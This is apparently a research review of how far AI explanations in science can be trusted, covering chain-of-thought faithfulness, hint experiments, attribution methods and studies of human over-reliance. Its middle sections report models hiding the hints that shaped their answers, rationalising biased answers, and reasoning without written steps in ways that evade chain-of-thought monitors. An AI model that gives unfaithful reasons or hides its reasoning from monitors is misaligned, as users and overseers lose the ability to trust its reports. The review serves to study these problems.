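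More capable models should make fewer mistakes of analysis, such as choosing too wide a time window, but they can also answer more questions from prior knowledge without using the data. In Zhang and Li's comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly but had the two lowest evidence-grounded accuracies. Biomni also answered every question correctly, and its evidence-grounded accuracy was second only to Haiku's. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without reporting that evidence was missing, and six agents are too few to establish a trend. Still, the comparison does not support the assumption that models with higher accuracy rely more on the data.

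## Evidence on whether models report the reasons behind their answers

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A model may base its answer on the data and still give an unfaithful explanation. That explanation can fit every data point, and its conclusion can be true, so scientists don't always need a faithful one.

### When faithful reasons matter

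The chemist could check for herself that the unexpected peak was heavier than her product by the mass of one solvent molecule. That difference is equally strong evidence for a reaction with the solvent even if the model reached its answer for some other reason and added the mass difference afterwards.

She is in a weaker position if the model writes that it compared the peak with a library of common contaminants and found no match, because that report is evidence only if the model ran the search. Suppose a real search would find a match 80 per cent of the time if the peak were an artefact, and never otherwise. A search without a match would lower her probability of an artefact from 0.70 to 0.32 and raise that of the solvent reaction from 0.25 to 0.57. If the model never ran the search and would have written the same sentence anyway, none of her probabilities should change. If she thinks it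 equally likely that the model searched and that it didn't, the probability of the solvent reaction should rise only to 0.35.

Faithful reasons also matter to anyone who plans to use the model again, because a model that reached the right answer from an irrelevant clue will fail when the clue is missing. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that a main reason to inspect a model is to check that it relies on meaningful patterns and not on artefacts or biases in its data. Peters required "faithful enough" explanations as one condition for trusting a model's developers, whereas Koskinen doubted that reconstructing the reasons afterwards could replace understanding.

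### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a language model's reasons directly from its weights, so researchers plant a reason and look for it in what the model writes. They first ask a question in the ordinary way. Then they ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. The usual score is

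faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so careful experimenters also repeat the question without the hint and adjust for answer changes that happen by chance.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential test of whether models' explanations mention the biases that affect their answers, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the right answer to every worked example was option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. The models instead changed their arguments to support the biased answer. For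 example, one problem asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. A model normally interpreted "the eighteen" as the eighteen-yard box and answered yes. When the examples favoured the answer "implausible", its explanation attributed the phrase to American football or golf.

Developers later trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

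How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but less than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score for a model therefore means little unless the hints used to measure it resemble the influences that the model's users care about.

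Scientists give models hints without intending to. A chemist who writes "we suspect contamination, but could you look at this peak?" has told the model which answer she expects. If the model then attributes the peak to contamination and cites only its shape, she can't tell whether her remark influenced the answer. She can find out with little effort by asking again in a new conversation without the remark, and once more with a remark suggesting that the solvent caused the peak.

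Hint experiments provide limited evidence because a model that mentions a planted hint may still omit other influences, and a model that doesn't mention it may have reached its answer for other good reasons. They also test only influences that an experimenter can insert into a prompt, which excludes most of what a model learned in training. *Lie to Me* describes a complementary approach in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake or paraphrase a step, and see whether the final answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after researchers remove half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half to produce the answer.

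### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Much of the recent work measures monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a feature of a model's behaviour from what it writes or does. This is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can contain errors and omissions and still reveal what a reader needs to know. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six such tests. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought without seeing the final answer. In some tests it has to detect an outside influence, such as a planted hint or an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose. In another it has to work out which theorems the first model applied. In a test similar to the chemist's problem, the task lacks necessary information, and the monitor has to predict whether the first model will report this or claim to have finished.

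OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. This is compatible with Anthropic's result about long unfaithful chains. A model that writes more usually reveals more, but a longer answer from the same model is not evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

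The advantage seems to be shrinking. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined two properties that make written reasoning less informative. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any steps, and the other is controllability, or how far it can shape its chain of thought when instructed to. Models whose basic training had made them better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written steps, and some changes of architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could increase controllability, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies, since a model that could leave out its reasons may still write them down, but they expect models to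 become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved without written working competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

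This makes the model's prose less useful as a record of its work. If an older model got a long calculation right, it had probably written out the steps because it needed them, but a newer one may reach the answer first and then write a derivation for the reader. The chemist can rely more on records that the model didn't write. If the search of the contaminant library ran as a separate program, the laboratory's log will contain the query and the matches. The log would establish that the search took place, but Zhang and Li proved that no single log can establish that the answer depended on the search.

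### How an attribution method assigns credit

Classifiers and other predictive models usually don't output explanations in words, so researchers use attribution methods to estimate which inputs mattered. SHAP, one of the most popular, is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

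Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a spectrum is contaminated from two readings, the humidity in the room and the strength of a water signal. For one spectrum, both are high. To find out what the classifier would predict without a reading, the method replaces it with values from other spectra and averages the results:

| Readings supplied | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
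| Humidity only | 0.70 |
| Water signal only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The credit for each reading depends on when it enters. If humidity comes first, it raises the prediction by 0.60, from 0.10 to 0.70, and the water signal then adds 0.20. If the water signal comes first, it adds 0.70 and humidity adds only 0.10. Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders:

- humidity: (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35
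- water signal: (0.70 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.80, which is exactly the gap between the average prediction of 0.10 and this spectrum's 0.90. For n features, the general formula for feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only those features. The factorials count the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A value can be negative, which means that the feature made the prediction less likely. Twenty features already have more than a million possible subsets, so in practice programs usually sample them or exploit the structure of the model.

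### Why the methods disagree

A simpler method removes one reading at a time from the complete set. Removing humidity lowers the prediction from 0.90 to 0.80, and removing the water signal lowers it to 0.70, so their scores are 0.10 and 0.20. Both look fairly unimportant because the classifier can use either one in place of the other. A third method measures how much the prediction would change if a reading changed very slightly. If the classifier's output has levelled off near 0.90, both readings score almost zero. All three methods give correct results for this classifier, but they measure different things.

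Even two versions of Shapley's rule can disagree. A second hypothetical classifier ignores humidity and predicts 0.90 when the water signal is high and 0.10 when it is low, with half of all spectra in each group. In the laboratory's records, the water signal is high exactly when the air is humid. One version of the method fills in a missing water signal with values from any spectrum, whatever its humidity. For a spectrum with a high water signal, it gives the water signal a score of 0.40 and humidity zero, which correctly describes what the classifier computes. However, this version requires giving the classifier combinations that never occur, such as dry air with a strong water signal. The other version fills in only values that fit the known humidity. High humidity then implies a high water signal, so the two readings receive 0.20 each. These scores reasonably describe the information in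 the data, but a chemist could easily take them to mean that the classifier uses humidity.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism. Many of these methods explain a complicated model with a simpler one or with a list of important variables. The paper argues that such a substitute can't be completely faithful, because if it were, the original model would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. It recommends that experts verify what models predict instead of trying to explain them after the fact. This objection is fair when someone presents a heat map as the whole of a model's reasoning, but it has less force against a narrow claim. The score of 0.35 for humidity is an exact measure of a precisely defined quantity, though there is a risk that readers will mistake it for a measure of something else.

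### Testing whether a highlighted feature matters

The most direct way to check a heat map is to cover the patch of the image it highlights, run the model again, and compare the effect with that of covering other patches of the same size. If the prediction falls no further than it does for a random patch, the highlighted patch had no special influence. Covering part of an image also creates a picture unlike any in the training data, which may change the prediction for unrelated reasons, so replacing the patch with something realistic is better.

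Researchers can also check whether a model relies on particular information by removing it from the data before training. Boge and Mosig describe how particle physicists tested networks that separate interesting collisions from background. Giving a network quantities calculated from known laws hardly improved its performance, which suggested that it had already extracted the same information from the raw data. When another team statistically removed that information from the data, performance collapsed. The physicists learned which information the networks used, but not how the networks stored or computed it.

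Researchers can test an attribution method by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the heat maps change. When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been showing what the networks had learned. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which made them look convincing.

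A feature that passes all of these checks influences the model, but it may not influence the phenomenon being modeled. Shapley values describe a relation between inputs and predictions, and as Boge and Mosig note, that relation isn't always causal. To find out whether humid air contaminates the chemist's samples, someone has to dry the air and measure the same sample again.

### From a heat map to a scientific explanation

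Boge and Mosig distinguish between using these methods to understand the model and using them to understand whatever in the world made its predictions succeed. For the second purpose, researchers need a readable representation of a pattern the model found, such as a heat map or a list of features, but they don't need to know everything about how the model works. They combine this representation with what they know about the subject to form a hypothesis, then test it with evidence from outside the data used to train and test the model. On this view, a heat map can't become a scientific explanation without the other steps.

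Their three medical and chemical examples come progressively closer to this ideal. In the first, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours. The heat maps seemed to pick out cancerous cells, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels. The team therefore compared the maps with chemical stains of the tissue that showed where the tumour was, and the two were consistent. This ruled out the bright-pixel explanation, but the researchers mainly learned about their network, since pathologists already knew what tumours look like.

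In the second, Wagner and colleagues used a network to identify tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, which helps predict whether immune therapy will work. One heat map highlighted regions rich in mucus, a feature biologists had already linked to the defect. The agreement is reassuring about the network, but Boge and Mosig do not count it as a test of the biological mechanism, because the researchers needed the mechanism to make sense of the map. Wetzel and colleagues similarly distinguish verifying that a model has learned a concept its users had in mind, which is usually easy, from discovering a concept they didn't have.

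In a third example, Feldmann and colleagues (2021) trained models made of many decision trees to separate compounds that act on two different proteins from those that act on only one. Earlier work had found no general rule for doing this, and a model trained on one pair of proteins usually did no better than guessing on another. The team used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that counted most towards a "two-protein" prediction and marked them on its structure. In several compounds, the marked atoms formed a complete caffeine molecule. The models also misclassified nearly all of the few one-protein compounds that contained caffeine, which is good independent evidence that they relied on it.

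This suggested the chemical hypothesis that a caffeine component causes certain compounds to act on both proteins. The team searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which other caffeine derivatives acted on both. Boge and Mosig conclude that no other reasonable explanation remained, which is too strong. The 2008 result was already published, and chemists don't choose molecules at random. If they had made and tested caffeine derivatives because they expected them to act on both proteins, that choice would also make caffeine common among the known two-protein compounds. Boge and Mosig suggest a better test, either comparing large and varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine, or altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the molecule still acts on both proteins.

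Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested their models' explanations with new experiments in *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning*. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to human cells, then trained neural networks on the results and applied them to about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising candidates, a search program reduced each molecule to a smaller piece that the networks still scored highly. Each piece amounted to a hypothesis that molecules built around it would kill the bacteria. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the groups built around these pieces. One group worked against strains resistant to standard antibiotics and reduced infections in mice.

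The antibiotic result doesn't depend on whether the search program correctly identified the networks' reasons, because the tests measured directly whether compounds killed the bacteria. Faithfulness still helped the team choose what to test. If the program had picked out pieces that the networks were not using, the team would probably have run its 283 tests on worse candidates.

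## Experiments on how explanations change people's reliance on AI

A chemist may accept a model's explanation of an unexpected peak in her data because it is well written, even if she knows how often the model is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study this by giving people AI answers, some of them deliberately wrong. They attach explanations to some of the answers and count how often people accept the answers.

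A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If it raises acceptance of both, it may only have made people more compliant. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, in cockpits and control rooms.

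### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight of them and saw one reply to each from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some replies gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The team produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to justify.

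| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) | Rating of its justification, right / wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67 | 78 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| With explanation | 78 | 83 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| With sources | 73 | 68 | 4.5 / 3.9 |
| With both | 80 | 77 | 6.0 / 5.4 |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Participants agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation, probably because the team had picked questions on which people's own guesses tend to be wrong. Explanations misled participants because, on average, they rated the justification of a wrong answer as highly as that of a right one, so they could not use how convincing an explanation seemed to judge whether the answer was correct. In the Bayesian terms the chemist used, a convincing explanation had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Explanations also made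 participants less inclined to ask further questions. When Theta was right, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 71 per cent of the time after an answer alone, but only 28 per cent of the time after an answer with an explanation.

The explanations also raised participants' overall accuracy, from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent, because they increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by only 5. Sources alone raised it to 52.6 per cent. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 72 per cent with explanations and 69 per cent with sources. Whether explanations or sources help more therefore depends on how often the AI is right, which researchers investigating an anomaly rarely know.

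Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues note that the sources language models supply often are not.

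Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it did not. An explanation can therefore help people catch an error if it contains something they can check on the spot. But the comparison rests on only three questions, and a better model might contradict itself less often and still be wrong.

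### Checking extracted data

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, tested a task closer to research. Scientists increasingly use AI tools to pull facts from papers into a table, and someone has to check the entries. The team asked 162 members of the public to check 15 entries from three popular articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 per cent of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the entry, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the entry.

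| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Right entries accepted (%) | Wrong entries accepted (%) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91 | 26 | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 | 84 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 98 | 60 | 5.4 |

The values in the two acceptance columns are approximate. They are calculated from the average accuracy and overall acceptance that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the entries were wrong.

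People who used the passages were faster than people with the whole article and about as good at telling right entries from wrong ones, though somewhat more inclined to reject. People who read the model's explanation were faster still, but they missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was 81 per cent, not significantly below the 86 per cent of those with the article. These figures understate the difference, because someone who accepted every entry without reading anything would have scored 70 per cent. Most of the harm came from entries that were lists or summaries, such as a study's main finding. On simple facts such as a location, the kind of support did not significantly affect accuracy.

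Two features of the experiment probably made the explanations more harmful than they had to be. The team prompted the model to justify each entry, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an entry was wrong instead. The instructions also told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the model that wrote the explanations had also extracted the original entries. Participants had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent second opinion, although it was closer to a model confirming its own output.

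### Persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should cause more over-reliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested this on 320 people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some saw only these, while others also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

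The team had predicted that accuracy would fall as explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance declined with the extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. The type of explanation had a small effect, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in reliance. Having an explanation at all seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was.

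Marusich and colleagues then asked why extra reliance on a fairly accurate AI had not improved decisions, and found that the increase came largely from cases in which the AI was wrong. The team had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the finding fits the data-extraction result. It also makes sense given the task, because a story about why a student with few absences would pass gave people no new facts and nothing to check the story against.

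### Evidence within reach

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, stated its certainty, and was wrong half the time. Participants could open two documents it had used with one click in the same window. They could either use the AI's verdict or say the claim needed more research.

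One group saw only the verdict and the certainty. A second also read an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents. A third read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed to phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The groups, in that order, used wrong verdicts 36, 39 and 32 per cent of the time, and right ones 73, 76 and 71 per cent. None of the differences between groups was significant.

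This doesn't prove that such explanations are harmless. Warren and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. The use of wrong verdicts rose from 36 to 39, or four points when calculated before rounding, which is about as large as the rise of almost five points that Kim and colleagues found. Participants could also choose "more research", which is easier than committing to an answer of their own. The experiment does show that explanations don't always cause the large increase in missed errors that Irons and colleagues saw.

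*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), may reconcile these results by suggesting that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. The data-extraction experiment fits this well, because the passages made the relevant text easier to find but left the judgement to the reader, while the explanation also supplied the judgement. Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, in which machines that gathered information often improved people's performance, while machines that recommended decisions made people worse at noticing errors.

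The idea also explains why the fact-checkers resisted wrong verdicts. About two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where checking meant following a link to another website, participants clicked about a quarter of the time. Even with the documents in the same window, explanations reduced checking. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that read one. Checking less apparently did them little harm, perhaps because the explanations contained enough of the evidence to judge the claims. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

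None of these experiments varied only the effort of checking, so the account remains a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues came closest. In their experiment, people agreed with wrong answers 83 per cent of the time when given an explanation alone, 68 per cent when given sources alone, and 77 per cent when given both. An explanation can evidently do harm even when people have sources to check it against, if they don't use them.

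The chemist can check a stated mass difference in seconds, but an explanation that the peak is "consistent with known solvent chemistry" gives her nothing to check. She may still find it satisfying enough to skip the deuterium test.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. In an influential 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had people make decisions about nutrition with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They compared ordinary explanations with three forcing designs, in which people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less, according to a summary by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your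 Mind?* (2025).

Other experiments in which people decide before seeing the AI's answer have been fairly encouraging. According to Spillner and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI, and Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that it made people less likely to agree with the AI. Agreeing less often is an improvement only when the AI is wrong, so the second result is harder to interpret.

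Spillner and colleagues' experiment shows that deciding first does not make people read what they are shown afterwards. They asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the prediction of an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had most influenced the prediction, presented as highlighting, text or a bar chart. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one, no better than if they had copied the AI every time.

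In some explanations, the team hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. This was a harsh test because everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole experiment, people spent roughly half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one.

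This pattern suggests a weakness in the method. If the chemist writes down "contamination" before asking a model, she will probably read its answer carefully if it names the solvent and quickly if it also names contamination. When they agree, she would therefore be likely to miss a mistake that she and the model had both picked up from the literature.

### Doctors and the opposite mistake

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who were paid a few dollars. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, also recruited medical doctors, about 20 in each condition. For each of 30 synthetic patients, the doctors chose among four diseases, saw the suggestion of a simulated AI that was right 71 per cent of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Without help, they were right 74 per cent of the time.

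Doctors sometimes over-relied on the AI despite their medical training and having made their own diagnosis first. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, doctors whose trust was high switched to its diagnosis 26 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. Under-reliance was more common. When the AI rightly contradicted them, they kept their own wrong diagnosis 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. People may defend an answer they have already committed to, so asking them to decide first to prevent over-reliance can encourage under-reliance.

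Members of the public make this mistake too. In the data-extraction experiment, people with only three passages rejected about 16 per cent of correct entries, while people with the full article rejected 9 per cent. Irons and colleagues suggest that the first group may have preferred to reject an entry when the passages did not settle whether it was correct. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which lay people used leading language models for medical advice. They identified the relevant condition less often than the models did alone, so some of the information the models could provide was evidently lost in the conversation. They also did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

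Under-reliance may do little harm when a model's suggestions are quick to check, since a researcher can check them without trusting the model. It is a more serious problem when checks take a lot of time or money and she has to choose which suggestions to check.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by changing what the AI showed. When a person's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its suggestion. When trust was high, it gave reasons why the suggestion might be wrong. Across the doctors' task and a similar one in which lay people answered school science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses reduced only over-reliance. The method depends on people reporting their trust after every problem, since the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. Participants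 also learned the right answer each time, which also helps. A scientist investigating a new anomaly gets no such feedback, so she has little basis for adjusting her trust.

### Showing the case for each hypothesis

A system can go beyond giving reasons against its suggestion and make no suggestion at all. In what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against each hypothesis and the user draws the conclusion. For the chemist, it might list contamination, the solvent reaction and a new compound, with the observations for and against each. This resembles how scientists are supposed to weigh rival explanations, and it avoids giving one explanation an advantage by presenting it as the system's answer.

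Direct evidence for such designs is still limited. Irons and colleagues report that explanations comparing two outcomes, or arguing both for and against a claim, have shown promise in fact-checking and may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. The effort of checking matters here too, because a language model can write a good case for a false hypothesis, and three fluent arguments may be no easier to judge than one. The design should help most when the user can look up or measure each piece of evidence. It does not solve the bad-lot problem, because the true cause may still be missing from the list.

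### From lay participants to scientists

These findings may not hold for scientists. An expert can sometimes see at once that an explanation is wrong, and a scientist whose name will be on the paper has more reason to check than a study participant paid four dollars. But experts may also be more confident in their first idea and quicker to dismiss an AI that contradicts it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that explanations could improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices, so the effects can differ with experience.

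*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant data set on scientists. Language models proposed hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own recent papers, and 5,259 of those scientists rated the hypotheses. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated those as more probable. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. They may be relying on the AI too little, or they may already have enough work. The study cannot show whether explanations mislead scientists, because nobody knows which of the hypotheses are true and the team did not compare hypotheses with and without explanations.

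A second reason for caution is that the tasks have known answers, which experimenters need in order to count over-reliance. In most of these experiments, a careful participant could in principle find the answer in an article or other document. No document contains the answer for a real anomaly, and the evidence needed to explain it may not exist until somebody does an experiment. If sources help by making answers easy to check, they may help much less with anomalies. The experimenters also chose how often the AI was wrong and usually showed one fixed reply, whereas a scientist can question a model at length.

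### Whether using AI weakens the ability to check it

Checking an explanation takes skill, which people normally acquire by solving problems themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with that learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

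The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent gap. The standardised difference was 0.74, a fairly large effect. The AI users were also not significantly faster on average. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code) and narrowest on questions about reading code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. Of the skills on the quiz, debugging is the most similar to diagnosing an anomaly, and it is the one programmers would need to check an AI's code.

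Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65 |
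| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The programmers who had the assistant find their errors scored lowest, and a researcher uses a model the same way when she asks it what went wrong with her data. Those who asked for explanations to understand the code scored well, so explanations can support learning even if they also encourage over-reliance. But the groups were tiny. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more skilled or more interested to begin with.

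Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, separated the amount of help from the amount of effort. They gave 124 graduates puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. In the middle phase, two of the three groups could spend a small number of points to learn the position of one object, which was always correct. Everyone worked alone before and after that phase. The group with cheap help improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for the group with no help, which is weak evidence that cheap help slowed learning. The groups ended up equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had had none.

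Wu and colleagues' statistical model linked improvement to the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. The number of requests made no difference once the model accounted for that share and for initial ability. People decided for themselves how long to try, so this is a correlation. Still, it suggests a second reason for the chemist to attempt a diagnosis before consulting an AI model: she gets practice at diagnosing, regardless of the model's answer.

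*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI but show flat or reduced ability without it, depending on how they use it. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding skills in general. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they show what people produced, not what they learned. Neither would show whether a doctoral student who has spent three years asking a model about every odd peak could diagnose one without it.

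## What observation and surveys show about researchers at work

Experimenters who plant wrong answers can count how many people accept them, but they choose the task and usually recruit people with little at stake. Other investigators have watched researchers use AI tools in their own work, or asked them about it. This is more realistic, but usually nobody knows which of the AI's answers were right. The studies therefore show a good deal about whether and how researchers check the AI's answers, but very little about whether the explanations they accepted were true. Most of the evidence concerns code and literature searches, and little of it concerns anomalies.

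### How researchers check AI-written code

In the summer of 2025, researchers who write code each described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether to accept the result. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 527 of these accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) and could classify 506. Almost all the respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities. About 40 per cent were student research assistants and 17 per cent were faculty. The most common tasks were preparing data (24 per cent of accounts), plotting (20), debugging (17), mathematical or scientific computing (12) and statistics (11).

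| Reported check | Share of accounts (%) |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8 |
| Inspected its output | 22.5 |
| Read the code | 19.4 |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2 |
| Used own knowledge or intuition | 11.1 |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9 |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5 |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8 |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8 |
| Asked another person | 2.0 |
| Worked the mathematics by hand | 1.2 |
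| Asked a different AI | 0.4 |

The most common check, whether the code runs without an error message, is one of the weakest, because code that runs can still compute the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues think the important question is whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI. A published result, a hand calculation or a colleague's review does so, at least in part. Accounts mentioning a reference, a known result, another person or a hand calculation total 99, so at most a fifth of respondents reported such a check.

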